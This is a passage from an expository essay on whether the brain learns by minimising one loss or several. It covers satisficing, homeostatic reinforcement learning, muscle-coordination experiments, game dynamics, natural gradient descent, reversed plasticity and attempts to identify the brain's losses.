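Rising activity strengthened the synapses, falling activity weakened them, and neither steady rate produced a significant change. Under a Hebbian rule that depends only on total activity, the rising and falling patterns would have the same effect, and a steady 50 Hz would strengthen the synapses most. The difference between rising and falling activity is the strongest evidence, at nearly four times its standard error. Rising activity differed from a steady 50 Hz by only about twice the standard error, so the evidence that steady activity has no effect is weaker.

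The experiment also leaves much of the theory untested. It was done in the hippocampus, not the neocortex, although O'Reilly's group applies the same rule to both. The experimenters always raised or lowered the activity of both neurons together, so the results don't show what happens when only one of them changes. The experiment did not involve a network, so it could not test whether errors travel between layers as the theory requires. Jang and colleagues say that the molecular basis is still unknown and treat the difference in enzyme speed as a prediction.

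O'Reilly does not claim that this is the only rule in the cortex. An earlier version of the model, in *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* (2020), combined error-driven learning with a mild Hebbian bias. He now also accepts a separate, much faster rule for output neurons in the hippocampus and in layer 5 of the neocortex. Under this rule, a prolonged electrical response in a neuron's outer branches changes synapses that were active within the previous few seconds. On his account, slow error-driven learning builds a general picture of the world, and the fast rule learns to read out whatever current behaviour needs. The fast rule has its own teaching signal, which comes from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex in the hippocampus. Its source in the neocortex is unclear.

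### One scale for choice

An animal that has to choose between eating and drinking needs a way to compare them. In a 2012 review of thirteen brain-imaging studies, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued that people make such choices by converting different rewards to a common scale, and that part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, represents value on that scale. This is a claim about how the brain compares options, and we can infer little from it about how the brain learns.

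Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not compute economic value when it chooses. Neurons whose activity rises with value could be tracking something correlated with it, such as attention, and an animal could learn directly what to do in each situation without first scoring the options. Consistent choices don't show that the brain computes value. Someone who always prefers apples to pears and pears to plums behaves as if the three had values of 3, 2 and 1, but a memorised ranking would produce the same choices.

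Inconsistent choices would be more informative. Suppose three options score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on taste, size and freshness, and an animal picks whichever option wins on two of the three features. It will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No fixed scale of value can produce that cycle. But a scale that changed with the animal's needs between choices could, so an experimenter would have to keep hunger and thirst constant.

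Vamplew and colleagues take a position between the two. They grant that the prefrontal region may hold something like a common currency, but the relative values of rewards in that currency change with the animal's needs. The value signal for food is higher when the animal is hungry, and the signal for drink is higher when it is thirsty. A currency like this can let the animal choose between rewards while its underlying needs stay separate.

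### If areas reduce different losses

If experimenters found two cortical areas reducing clearly different losses, Silver and colleagues would have to concede almost nothing, because they already allow subgoals inside the agent. They would face a problem only if the areas' losses worked against reward and experience did not correct them. The finding would rule out the stronger idea that one reward signal directly teaches every synapse, but their hypothesis does not require that idea.

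The free energy principle could also accommodate the discovery that different brain areas reduce different errors. In a hierarchical model, the total free energy is a sum of errors at different levels, so each area can reduce its own error while the whole brain reduces one quantity. If an area reduced something missing from a specific model's sum, that model would fail, but a theorist could then write a new one that included it. This makes the claim of a single objective hard to disprove, and a proof that a wide class of effective learning rules amounts to natural gradient descent on a single loss raises the same difficulty more generally.

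O'Reilly's theory is more vulnerable to contrary evidence. He would have to restrict it if an area learned mainly from something other than prediction, as he has already done for output neurons, or if steady activity reliably changed synapses in a cortical area. His single learning principle does allow areas that predict different things to have different errors. Some modellers have also trained one network on one predictive loss and obtained units resembling both main streams of visual cortex.

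The common-currency view is compatible with any number of losses, as long as their results are compared on one scale when the animal chooses. Its defenders would have to weaken or abandon it if areas with conflicting goals settled the conflict without such a scale, for instance by letting the most urgent need control behaviour until it was satisfied.

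## The case that the brain satisfices instead of optimising

In 1956 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon asked how simple an organism's way of choosing could be while still producing the adaptive behaviour seen in people and animals. He imagined an animal that moves along branching paths and can see only a few steps ahead. It walks at random until it sees food, goes there, eats, and rests until it is hungry again. It never compares one source of food with another. Its survival depends mainly on how common food is and how long it can last between meals.

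Suppose each step gives a one-in-ten chance of seeing food. An animal that can walk 50 steps on a full stomach fails to find any with probability 0.9⁵⁰ (about 0.005). One that can walk 100 steps fails with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰ (about 0.00003), so a larger store can make up for a lot of poor judgement. An animal can meet several needs this way if it can store enough to attend to them in turn. Simon concluded that such an animal needs no utility function, a scale that scores every combination of food, water and safety.

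### Aspiration levels

Simon's animal satisfices, which means it stops searching as soon as it finds an option that reaches its aspiration level, the point at which it counts something as good enough. In a later version of the theory, this level rises after success and falls after failure. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, published a year before the 1956 paper, had already argued that some of the limits on a choice lie "within the skin of the biological organism". An animal's capacity for calculation restricts its options, just as its top speed does.

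An animal with a separate aspiration level for each need behaves differently from one that maximises a weighted sum. In the earlier choice between a field, a burrow and a hedge, the hedge offered 4 units each of food and safety, but no weighting of the two made it the best option. An animal with an aspiration level of 3 for both accepts the hedge and rejects the other two, because the field offers no safety and the burrow offers no food. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* makes the same point about artificial agents, with the example that eating twice as much does not make up for having nothing to drink.

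An animal that maximised the smaller of the two amounts would also choose the hedge, but it would keep looking for somewhere better, whereas the satisficing animal would stop.

A satisficing brain still has to decide which need to attend to first. *How the brain resolves conflicts between needs across time*, a doctoral thesis, discusses the old puzzle of a donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and stands midway between food and water. The donkey could take whichever it notices first without comparing anything. To serve the more urgent need, it would have to compare hunger with thirst, but it still wouldn't have to score the options.

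### Habitual muscles

Movement is a good place to look for satisficing because the body can do the same thing in many ways. One computer model of the human arm has 50 muscles for seven independent joint movements, so countless muscle combinations produce the same motion. According to optimal control theory, the brain picks the combination with the lowest cost, usually some mixture of effort and error. In *Learning to Use Muscles*, the biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb (2021) rejects this theory. He has argued since 2012 that it requires a single known cost function, simple noise, and a model of the body that the brain can run backwards, from the desired movement to the muscle commands. He doubts that living bodies meet any of these conditions. He thinks people learn a repertoire of movements that work well enough by trial and error, then recall and blend them.

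In *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal* (2012), de Rugy, Loeb and Carroll tested this on fifteen volunteers, including two of the researchers. Each volunteer pushed with a fixed wrist to move a cursor to one of 16 targets arranged in a circle. Electrodes recorded the activity of five wrist muscles, and a computer used the recordings to simulate a force that closely matched the real one. The simulated force then drove the cursor, so the experimenters could change a muscle's simulated strength without touching the arm.

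Experimenters set the simulated pull of one muscle to zero for six volunteers. Using that muscle was now wasted effort, so an optimal controller that penalised effort would have gradually stopped using it. Instead, the muscle's activity rose to 2.87 times its previous level and had not fallen after 768 trials, or about an hour and a half. The volunteers hit the targets by changing the direction and strength of their push, and they produced each new push with their usual muscle pattern for it.

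The other three experiments gave similar results. Volunteers kept using a muscle after the experimenters made its simulated force unusually noisy. When the experimenters temporarily damaged a real wrist muscle, cutting its force by an estimated 15 to 72 per cent, volunteers scaled up their old pattern instead of reorganising it. When the experimenters simulated how muscles pull in a palm-up forearm while the real forearm was palm-down, the muscle patterns tended to suit the real posture.

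The results of the virtual experiments may have another explanation. The disconnected muscle still pulled on the wrist, so the brain may have attributed the change to the display and kept controlling the arm as before. The experiment with real damage is less open to this objection, but it also lasted only about two hours.

Loeb accepts that the results fit equally well with a rival theory, that the nervous system can only switch muscles on in a few fixed groups, called synergies. If so, the volunteers could not have stopped using one muscle even if they had tried. His evidence against this theory comes from a simulation of five wrist muscles. Three synergies accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in muscle activity, which researchers usually consider enough, but they produced aiming errors of over 30 per cent. The error fell below 10 per cent only when there were as many synergies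 as muscles. People aim better than the simulation did with only a few synergies, so they probably do not depend on a few fixed groups.

Habits can also change. Loeb describes a macaque that made several hundred rapid elbow movements a day. For the first week it used three elbow muscles in similar proportions, but it gradually shifted the work of accelerating the forearm to the two that could do it more efficiently. In a two-hour experiment, an optimiser that takes weeks to adjust would look the same as an animal acting from habit. *Neuromuscular control*, a review of muscle coordination, reports that people's muscle activity and energy use fall as they learn new tasks, which is further evidence that effort matters.

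Attempts to predict muscle patterns by minimising effort have had mixed success. *Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation* describes an earlier comparison by Buchanan and Shreeve, who tried several cost functions on 11 elbow muscles and 5 wrist muscles. None reliably predicted the measured activity, and the choice of function made little difference. These failures are evidence against the cost functions tested, but a defender of optimal control can propose another. *The reserve of joint torque determines movement coordination* lists candidates including mechanical cost, metabolic energy and comfort, and reports no consensus on which belong in the function.

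Good-enough solutions may be easy to find. Loeb describes a simulated arm with six muscles and a network modelled on the spinal cord, in which the learner adjusted 438 settings. Starting from random settings, it always found a combination that reached the targets with realistic movements and energy use. Different starting points led to very different settings, as they would for a satisficing learner that stops as soon as it reaches an acceptable range. But an optimiser would also end up with different settings if many combinations were equally good.

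### Several set points, one reward

Homeostasis, the process of keeping quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near their set points, sounds like satisficing. However, the best-known theory of how animals learn to do it is a theory of optimisation. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, treat the state of the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each need. The animal's drive, D, measures how far this point is from the set points:

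D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first need, h₁* is its set point, and n and m are constants that control the shape of the function. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

With n and m both equal to 2, the drive is ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water, so its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. Eating 3 units of food lowers the drive to 4, for a reward of 1. Drinking 3 units of water lowers it to √(9 + 1), or about 3.16, for a reward of 1.84, so water is the better choice. If the animal were not thirsty, the same meal would give a reward of 3. Thirst makes food less rewarding in this theory, much as hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. Drinking too much can also raise the drive, because an animal that is 1 unit short of water and drinks 3 ends up 2 units above its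 set point.

Keramati and Gutkin prefer n to be larger than m, with both above 1, because the same meal is then more rewarding to a hungrier animal. With n = 4, m = 2 and a single need, going from 4 units short to 3 gives a reward of 16 − 9 = 7, while going from 2 units short to 1 gives 4 − 1 = 3.

They also prove that an animal that maximises this reward keeps its body as stable as possible, provided it discounts later rewards, giving them less weight. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a fraction γ, the discounted total equals D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …), where D₀ is the drive now and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at later steps. The animal can't change D₀, so it can raise the total only by lowering the later drives. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final one, so an animal could wander dangerously far from its set points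 without reducing its total reward, as long as it came back in the end.

The theory explains behaviour that a simple rule of acting when something runs low would not. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a warning signal. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance. A satisficing animal could do this too, but only if it applied its aspiration levels to its predicted state as well as its present one.

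Keramati and Gutkin's theory has a set point for every need, but it combines all the deviations into one drive before it calculates the reward. It therefore belongs with the single-objective theories, as an example of a reward that depends on the animal's state. They equate the drive with the surprise in Friston's free energy principle by assuming that the body is rarely in a high-drive state. If the set points for food and safety are both 4, an animal minimising this drive would also choose the hedge, which is at a distance of zero from the set points, while the field and the burrow are each at √(6² + 4²), or about 7.2.

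### One learner for each need

An agent can keep its needs separate until it chooses an action, instead of combining them in the reward. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built agents that do this in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. The agents moved around a small grid with four resources, each concentrated in its own area, and saw only the nine squares around them. Each agent had four internal levels, each with a set point of 5. All four levels started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 at every step, so an agent that stayed beside one resource ran short of the other three.

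One agent had a single network that learned from a reward like Keramati and Gutkin's, with all four needs combined in one drive. The other had four smaller networks, each with a reward for one need. Every network estimated how much future reward each possible move would bring. The second agent added up its four networks' estimates and took the move with the highest total. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, so neither had an advantage in size.

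Over 30,000 steps, the agent with four learners reached stable levels sooner than the single learner. The single learner did well only if it first explored through a long period of random moves, whereas the four learners did as well or better when only about one move in a hundred was random. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the learners explore for one another, because the one seeking water takes the others to places they would not have chosen.

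Halfway through some runs, the experimenters fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the agents had met. The agent with four learners kept the other three levels steady, but the single learner lost control of them and showed no clear recovery. The formula for the drive may explain part of this difference. Dulberg and colleagues used n = 4 and m = 2, and the fixed level was 15 units from its set point. If another need improved from 2 units short to 1 while the remaining two were at their set points, the single learner earned a reward of 4 − 1 = 3 before the level was fixed, but √(15⁴ + 2⁴) − √(15⁴ + 1⁴), or about 0.03, afterwards. The separate learners' rewards did not shrink. The comparison therefore changed how the needs combine as well as the number of learners. With m = 1, the single learner's reward would not have shrunk either.

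The group's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports the same advantages in a variety of environments, and that separate learners coped better as the number of needs grew. These results still come from simulations, and in the 2022 version eating had no effect on thirst, the resources never ran out, and the needs all started at the same level. A real animal that eats salty food becomes thirstier, and a learner that attends only to hunger has no reason to account for this.

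The results are better evidence for several losses than for satisficing. Each of the four learners tries to get its own need as close as possible to that need's set point, and the agent then maximises the sum of their estimates. Neither agent stops trying to improve a need once it is close enough.

### Satisficing redescribed as optimisation

Satisficing may just be optimising a loss with a flat bottom. In the earlier example with two losses on one weight, the satisficing learner accepted any weight that kept both losses at or below 2.25. Suppose a learner instead minimises the total amount by which the losses exceed 2.25. This loss is zero throughout the acceptable range, and gradient descent with small steps stops close to whichever edge of that range is nearer its starting point, as the satisficing learner did.

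A theorist can describe any satisficing rule as minimising a loss, by finding out which states the animal accepts and giving them a loss of zero. But the loss then only summarises what the animal has already done. To be useful, the loss must have its range of acceptable states fixed in advance. It then predicts that practice brings no systematic improvement within that range. The macaque that slowly changed how it used its elbow muscles seems to be a counterexample, since its first pattern already worked. A satisficing theorist could answer that success had raised the animal's aspiration level, the standard it accepts as good enough. That is a legitimate reply, but if every success raises the level, satisficing becomes a slow form of optimisation, so the theorist has to specify how far the level can rise.

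Another reply is that satisficing is the best policy once we account for the effort of searching. Suppose an animal inspects options one at a time, their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each inspection reduces the animal's net payoff by 0.02. If the best option so far has value z, one more inspection improves on it by (1 − z)²/2 on average. This gain exceeds 0.02 only while z is below 0.8, so the animal should accept the first option worth at least 0.8. An optimiser would therefore behave exactly like a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8.

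Thinking also uses resources. *Control when confidence is costly* (2024) analyses an agent that is penalised for holding precise beliefs about the world, and finds that it can do better overall by performing slightly worse at its task. An essay on Edge describes a standard called bounded optimality, which considers how long a decision takes as well as how good it is. Simon's wandering animal might be optimal by this standard, but that could be because evolution selected a good rule, without the animal's brain minimising anything.

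The two accounts predict different behaviour when the price of an inspection changes. If it rises from 0.02 to 0.08, the best threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6. An optimiser that knows the new price should lower its threshold at once, whereas a satisficer should hold out for 0.8 until repeated failures lower its aspiration level. The wrist experiments are similar, since de Rugy and colleagues made the habitual muscle pattern wasteful but left the targets within reach. Their results are evidence against the brain quickly recalculating the best pattern. They don't rule out an optimising brain that keeps the old pattern because relearning would take more effort than it would save in an hour or two. Weeks of practice with the same altered muscle would help to distinguish this from satisficing, because the effort saved by a better pattern would keep growing.

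Keramati and Gutkin propose a test for appetite in which an animal presses a lever for a 1-gram reward that drops to 0.125 grams after an hour. If the animal acts only when its internal level falls below a threshold, it should go straight from a slow, steady rate of pressing to a faster one. If it tries to stay as close as possible to its set point, it should press in a short burst before settling into the faster rate. Very large rewards offer another test. An animal that minimises distance from a set point should avoid a portion that takes it too far past the target, while an animal that only wants enough should be indifferent to the surplus.

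## When several loss functions amount to one

A theorist can describe an animal that settles for good enough as an optimiser by choosing a loss with a flat bottom. Similar redescriptions can turn several losses into one, or make one set of synaptic changes look like the optimisation of several losses. The three views therefore disagree partly about wording. The rest of the disagreement depends on which synapses each loss changes and how much a theory specifies before anyone looks at the data.

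### Losses that share their synapses

If the same synapses follow the gradients of several losses added together, they follow the gradient of a single loss, the sum. The losses don't have to act at the same time. Suppose an animal learns from the loss (w − 1)² in the morning and from (w + 1)² in the evening, and each lesson subtracts one hundredth of the slope from w. The weight ends up alternating between about 0.01 and −0.01, close to 0, which minimises the equally weighted sum.

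The weighting can also change with the animal's state. If each need's gradient is weighted in proportion to its own loss, the synapses follow the gradient of half the sum of the squared losses. If only the need with the largest loss drives learning at any time, they follow the gradient of the largest loss. But suppose hunger makes an animal learn less about danger, while danger has no effect on what it learns about food. If both losses depend on the same two or more weights, but in different ways, no single loss has the combined changes as its gradient.

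A fixed weighting also restricts where learning can end, just as no weighting of food and safety selects the hedge. The mathematicians Indraneel Das and John Dennis described the general problem in 1997. A Pareto front is the set of results where no loss can be lowered without raising another, and minimising weighted sums misses the parts of the front that bulge towards higher losses. For example, let w lie between 0 and 1, and let the losses be 1 − w² and 1 − (1 − w)². Raising w lowers one and raises the other, so every value of w is on the front. At w = 0.5 both losses are 0.75. But every weighted sum of the two has its minimum at 0 or 1, and gradient descent on it moves away from the compromise to one of those extremes. A learner that always reduces the larger loss does settle at 0.5, so a single loss, the larger of the two, can still reach the compromise.

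### Areas with losses of their own

Marblestone and colleagues propose that separate brain areas each reduce their own loss, in which case there may be no single equivalent loss. In *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019), Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues analysed artificial systems built this way, such as generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

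Their simplest example has two parts, which could be two brain areas, with one weight each, x and y. The weight x changes to reduce the loss xy, and y changes to reduce the loss −xy. The slope of xy with respect to x is y, so x falls at the rate y. The slope of −xy with respect to y is −x, so y rises at the rate x. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, y begins to rise, which makes x fall. When x becomes negative, y starts falling too. The point (x, y) moves round a circle for ever, because x² + y² changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x), which is zero.

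Each area's loss swings between −0.5 and 0.5 during each lap. No other loss that depends only on x and y could fall all the way round, because it must return to its old value after each lap. With steps of finite size, the state also drifts outwards. If each step moves the weights by a tenth of the slopes, the distance from the centre grows from 1 to about 1.64 in a hundred steps. Letcher and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the total energy of a closed system stays constant while the system keeps moving.

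The gradient test that Marblestone and colleagues proposed for pairs of synapses also works between areas. A single loss exists only if raising y changes the slope for x at the same rate as raising x changes the slope for y. In the circling example the rates are 1 and −1. If the losses are instead x² + xy and y² + xy, both rates are 1, and the two areas together descend the single loss x² + xy + y². The sum of their losses is x² + 2xy + y², so a theorist who identified both losses correctly and added them would predict the wrong changes.

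Letcher and colleagues show that the interactions in any such system divide into a symmetric part, like those of ordinary gradient descent, and an opposed part, like those of the circling example. Most systems have both. Suppose each area's loss also includes a small penalty for a large weight, so that the losses become xy + x²/4 and −xy + y²/4. The rates are still 1 and −1, so no loss has these changes as its gradient. But the state now spirals inwards, and each lap reduces its distance from the centre to about 4 per cent of what it was. The quantity x² + y² falls throughout, although it is neither area's loss. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the first area's own loss rises at first, even though the system as a whole is settling. One area's loss can therefore be a poor measure of whether learning is working. Engineers have the same problem with generative adversarial networks, in which neither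 network's loss is a useful guide to the quality of the images.

Temporal-difference learning, a standard model of how animals learn to predict reward, also belongs in this mixed class. It moves each prediction towards the prediction that follows it. Suppose a light comes before a tone and the tone comes before a drop of juice worth 1. The tone's prediction moves towards 1, and the light's prediction moves towards the tone's. Raising the tone's prediction changes how fast the light's prediction moves, but raising the light's prediction doesn't affect how the tone's moves, so the rates don't match. Etienne Barnard pointed out in 1993 that this kind of learning does not follow the exact gradient of any loss function. Still, with small steps both predictions reach 1, and the sum of their squared distances from 1 keeps falling until they do.

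### Changing the yardstick

In the spiral and in the reward predictions, some loss falls throughout, even though the changes don't follow its gradient. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) proved in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* that such learning still counts as gradient descent if the theorist can choose how to measure distance.

The direction of steepest descent depends on how distance is measured, because it is the direction that lowers the loss most for a step of a given length. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, illustrate this with a mountaineer who plans the steepest route by drawing a line at right angles to the contours on a map. If the map is skewed, the same method gives a different route. Natural gradient descent is steepest descent with a chosen metric, a way of measuring distance that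 can count steps in some directions as longer than others and can vary from place to place.

Shoji and colleagues build the yardstick from the learning rule's own step. Let g be the list of changes that the rule makes to the weights, and let d be the gradient with its signs reversed, which is the ordinary downhill direction. For a small step, the loss falls if d·g, the sum of the products of their entries, is positive. The squared length of any other step s is then

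(d·s)² / (d·g) + (p₁·s)² + (p₂·s)² + …

where p₁, p₂ and so on are directions at right angles to g, one fewer than the number of weights. All of the p terms are zero for the rule's own step, so that step is short compared with others that lower the loss as much. Shoji and colleagues also prove that every yardstick that works has this form.

The network with two weights gives a concrete case. At u = 2 and v = 3 the slopes are 12 and 8, so d is (−12, −8). An earlier example lowered u and raised v by equal amounts, which makes g proportional to (−1, 1) and d·g equal to 12 − 8 = 4. For a step that changes u by a and v by b, one suitable squared length is

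(12a + 8b)²/4 + 26(a + b)²

By this measure, the step (−1, 1) has length 2 and lowers the loss at a rate of 4, or 2 per unit of length. A step along the ordinary gradient, (−12, −8), has a length of about 146 and lowers the loss at a rate of 208, or 1.43 per unit. The step (−1, 1) is now the steepest, even though it moves v in the wrong direction.

The distortion this requires depends on the angle ψ between the rule's step and the ordinary downhill direction. One measure of distortion is the condition number, which compares the squared lengths of the longest and shortest steps that an ordinary ruler would call equal. The smallest condition number that any suitable yardstick can have is

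(1 + |sin ψ|) / (1 − |sin ψ|)

This condition number is 1 when the two directions agree, 3 at 30 degrees, about 14 at 60 degrees and about 13,000 at 89 degrees. The step in the example is 79 degrees off, which gives 102. The same formula applies to the random trial-and-error rule that Raman and O'Leary analysed. With a million synapses, the best yardstick for that rule has a condition number of about 6 million. The theorem puts this rule and backpropagation in one class, but it would be odd to conclude that they are the same kind of learning.

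The theorem's conditions are mild. The loss can rise temporarily as long as it is always lower after some fixed interval, because its average over that interval then falls continuously. The steps have to be small, and for a rule with random changes the result applies to the average change. Shoji and colleagues applied the theorem to feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random connections. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and calculated the yardstick that links its weight changes to the true gradient. The loss sometimes rose from one step to the next, but its average fell.

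The proof does not show that the gradient is fundamental to all learning, although Shoji and colleagues take their result to support that idea. Because the formula for the yardstick contains g, a theorist has to know how the synapses changed before writing it down, so it can redescribe a learning rule but not predict one.

Surace and colleagues had pointed out four years earlier that a loss predicts the path of learning only when combined with a metric. An unrestricted metric for n weights involves n(n + 1)/2 separate functions, which is 3 for the small network and about 500 billion for a million synapses. Results can differ even for a single quantity. Suppose x starts at 2 and learning reduces (x − 1)². Gradient descent on x reduces it to about 1.61 in the time that gradient descent on the square root of x reduces x to about 1.07. The two calculations differ only in which variable the theorist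 chooses to adjust.

This is a practical problem for synapses, whose strength depends both on the probability that they release a signal and on the size of the response. Surace and colleagues discuss a theory in which both quantities change by gradient descent. The measurements fit an ordinary Euclidean metric if response size is suitably scaled, but there are probably too few of them to rule out a metric based on energy. Surace and colleagues propose choosing the metric on biological grounds and making it an explicit part of the theory. It could reflect the energy needed to change each quantity, or treat equal percentage changes as equal steps.

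The construction also directly implies, though Shoji and colleagues do not say so, that an update that lowers two different losses is natural gradient descent on each of them. Suppose maintaining the synapses uses energy u² + v². At u = 2 and v = 3 the slopes of this energy are 4 and 6, so a rule that lowers u and leaves v alone reduces both the energy and the task error. This is the steepest step for the error under the yardstick (12a + 8b)²/12 + b², and the steepest step for the energy under (4a + 6b)²/4 + b². The yardsticks have to differ because a yardstick and a step together determine the gradient, and the error and the energy have different gradients. The step is also natural gradient descent on every weighted sum of the error and the energy with positive weights.

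So we can't tell how many losses the brain has by showing that a synaptic rule is natural gradient descent. An algorithm designed to find steps that reduce several losses at once would also count as natural gradient descent on any one of them. A theorist also can't identify the real loss by choosing the one with the least distorted metric, because the distortion depends on the units used for each weight.

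### Synapses that change in the wrong direction

*Curl Descent* (Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic, 2025) appears to contradict Shoji and colleagues by describing learning rules that reduce a loss without being gradient descent on any objective. Ninou and colleagues start from the variety of plasticity in real brains, where the same local signals can strengthen one synapse and weaken another. They model this by computing the ordinary gradient and then reversing the sign of the change at some synapses. "Curl" is the mathematical term for the rotating part of a flow.

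Their smallest case has the same form as the network with two weights. With an input of 1 and a target of 4, u changes in the correct direction and v in exactly the wrong one. In effect, u reduces the loss while v reduces the negative of the loss, so the two weights work against each other like x and y in the circling example. With very small steps, the changes again conserve a quantity, here u² + v², so the weights can only move round a circle, and what happens next depends on where they start.

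| Starting weights | Squared error under the reversed rule | Is it natural gradient descent? |
|---|---|---|
| u = 2, v = 3 | Falls from 4 towards 0 | Yes, on the squared error |
| u = 3, v = 2 | Rises from 4 to 6.25, then falls towards 0 | Yes, on the squared error averaged over a long enough interval |
| u = 1, v = 1 | Swings between 9 and 25 for ever | No, not on any fixed loss |

Weights that start at 2 and 3 settle at about 1.17 and 3.41, whose product is 4. Weights that start at 3 and 2 settle at the same values, but the output first climbs from 6 to 6.5. Weights that start at 1 and 1 never reach a product of 4, because that requires their squares to add up to at least 8, and here the sum stays at 2. Ninou and colleagues show that a correct solution is stable only if v is larger in magnitude than u. Every correct solution is stable under ordinary gradient descent, so reversing one weight's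 rule makes half of them unstable.

The table also reconciles the two papers. Ninou and colleagues are right that no loss has the reversed rule as its ordinary gradient, and that the rule has no natural gradient form where the weights circle. Shoji and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the circling weights, because no fixed loss can keep falling around a closed loop, but it does cover the starting weights from which learning succeeds. Ninou and colleagues object that the matrix relating their rule to the gradient has negative as well as positive eigenvalues, so it can't serve as a measure of distance, because some directions would have a negative squared length. That is true of the matrix that simply reverses a sign, but wherever the squared error is falling, Shoji and colleagues' construction gives a different matrix that produces the same step and gives every direction a positive length.

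Shoji and colleagues also extend their theorem to losses that depend on time. Even the circling weights would then qualify, because a loss defined as minus the time elapsed always falls. No one would call that circling learning, so describing a rule as gradient descent means little unless the theorist names the loss beforehand.

Larger networks can tolerate considerable reversed plasticity. Ninou and colleagues analysed networks with many inputs, one middle layer and a single output, which learned to copy another network of the same shape. When they reversed the learning rule at connections into the middle layer, correct solutions stayed stable only if there were fewer than about 0.3 inputs per middle neuron. This limit depended little on the proportion of connections reversed. At connections from the middle layer to the output, the proportion mattered a great deal, and solutions could stay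 stable only if no more than half were reversed.

They then simulated networks of 220 neurons to see what happens past these limits. Too much reversal at the connections into the middle layer made the weights change chaotically and destroyed performance. Too much at the output connections made the error rise sharply, but it fell again as the network reached another good solution. In a separate network with 100 inputs, 10 middle neurons and curved response functions, reversing the rule at just one of 1,010 weights made learning faster than ordinary gradient descent. Some advantage remained with up to half of the output weights reversed. Reversal probably helps because gradient descent slows down near places where the loss is almost flat, and a synapse that briefly raises the error can move the network past them.

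These networks are much simpler than cortex. They had random inputs and a single output, and in the 220-neuron simulations the experimenters rescaled the weights after every pass through the data to stop them growing or shrinking. Still, the results show that synapses changing against the gradient are not enough to establish a second objective. The changes might serve another goal, such as keeping activity within bounds, or they might be a peculiarity of the cell type that the rest of the network can compensate for.

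### Many losses behind one result

Bredenberg (2022), in *Normative theories of synaptic plasticity for representation and perceptual discrimination*, gives a short proof that experimenters could not identify a circuit's loss function by observing either its final state or every change along the way.

If a circuit's weights minimise a loss L, they also minimise any increasing function of L, such as its cube, because the function keeps the values in the same order. Any small change to the weights that lowers L also lowers these infinitely many other losses, because by the chain rule the gradient of each one is the gradient of L multiplied by a positive number at each point. If we know only the final weights, even more losses fit, because any loss with its minimum at those weights will do.

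This ambiguity is harmless if the candidates are a loss and its cube, since both rank states in the same order. It matters more when the candidates describe different purposes. Bredenberg and Savin give the example of neurons that keep their excitatory and inhibitory inputs in balance. Some researchers have suggested that synapses change to preserve this balance, but in more recent theories it is a by-product of learning to predict sensory input. Similarly, a circuit may change its synapses in much the same way whether it is learning to model the causes of its input, preserve as much information as possible or remove noise, and experiments with simple stimuli may not distinguish these cases.

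A theorist could say that a circuit's objective is to do exactly what it does. That would fit any experimental result, so it explains nothing. Bredenberg and Savin therefore judge an objective by how simple it is and how many phenomena it explains. By that standard, combining a hundred terms into one loss after the fact is no better than proposing a hundred separate losses.

Bredenberg's proof covers only increasing functions applied to the whole loss, not those applied to the error on each trial. Suppose a target appears at position 0 on four trials out of five and at position 10 on the fifth, and a person has to choose one place to aim. The average squared error is smallest at 2, and the average absolute error is smallest at 0. Both losses fall as the aim gets closer to the target on any single trial, but over all five trials they are smallest at different aims, and an experimenter can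 see which aim people learn.

### Three ways to look for the brain's losses

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a long survey of what neuroscience could offer AI safety, assesses three ways of finding out what the brain's losses are. The practical reason for finding out is that researchers could then give AI systems the desirable losses and rewards behind human behaviour and leave out others, such as those behind aggression.

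One way to identify the brain's loss is to train artificial networks on different losses and see whose internal activity best matches brain recordings. This has been productive in vision, hearing, movement and navigation. For example, networks trained to recognise objects develop activity that resembles activity in the visual areas involved in object recognition. But the approach has stalled as a way of identifying a loss. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark that compares models with neural recordings, scores on nine sets of visual recordings had stayed flat for about six years, while scores on other machine-learning benchmarks rose until there was little left to gain. In language, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted brain responses to podcasts equally well. The listeners spoke only English, so their brains cannot have been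 trained to translate German.

The survey offers three explanations. The models may be too alike, the scores may not be sensitive enough to tell one loss from another, and small changes in how researchers calculate the scores can reorder the rankings. The language result suggests a more basic explanation, that quite different tasks can require the same knowledge of words and grammar and so produce similar internal activity. In that case, a better score would not separate them. It could help to choose stimuli for which the candidate models predict different responses, and to test the models by stimulating neurons as well as recording from them.

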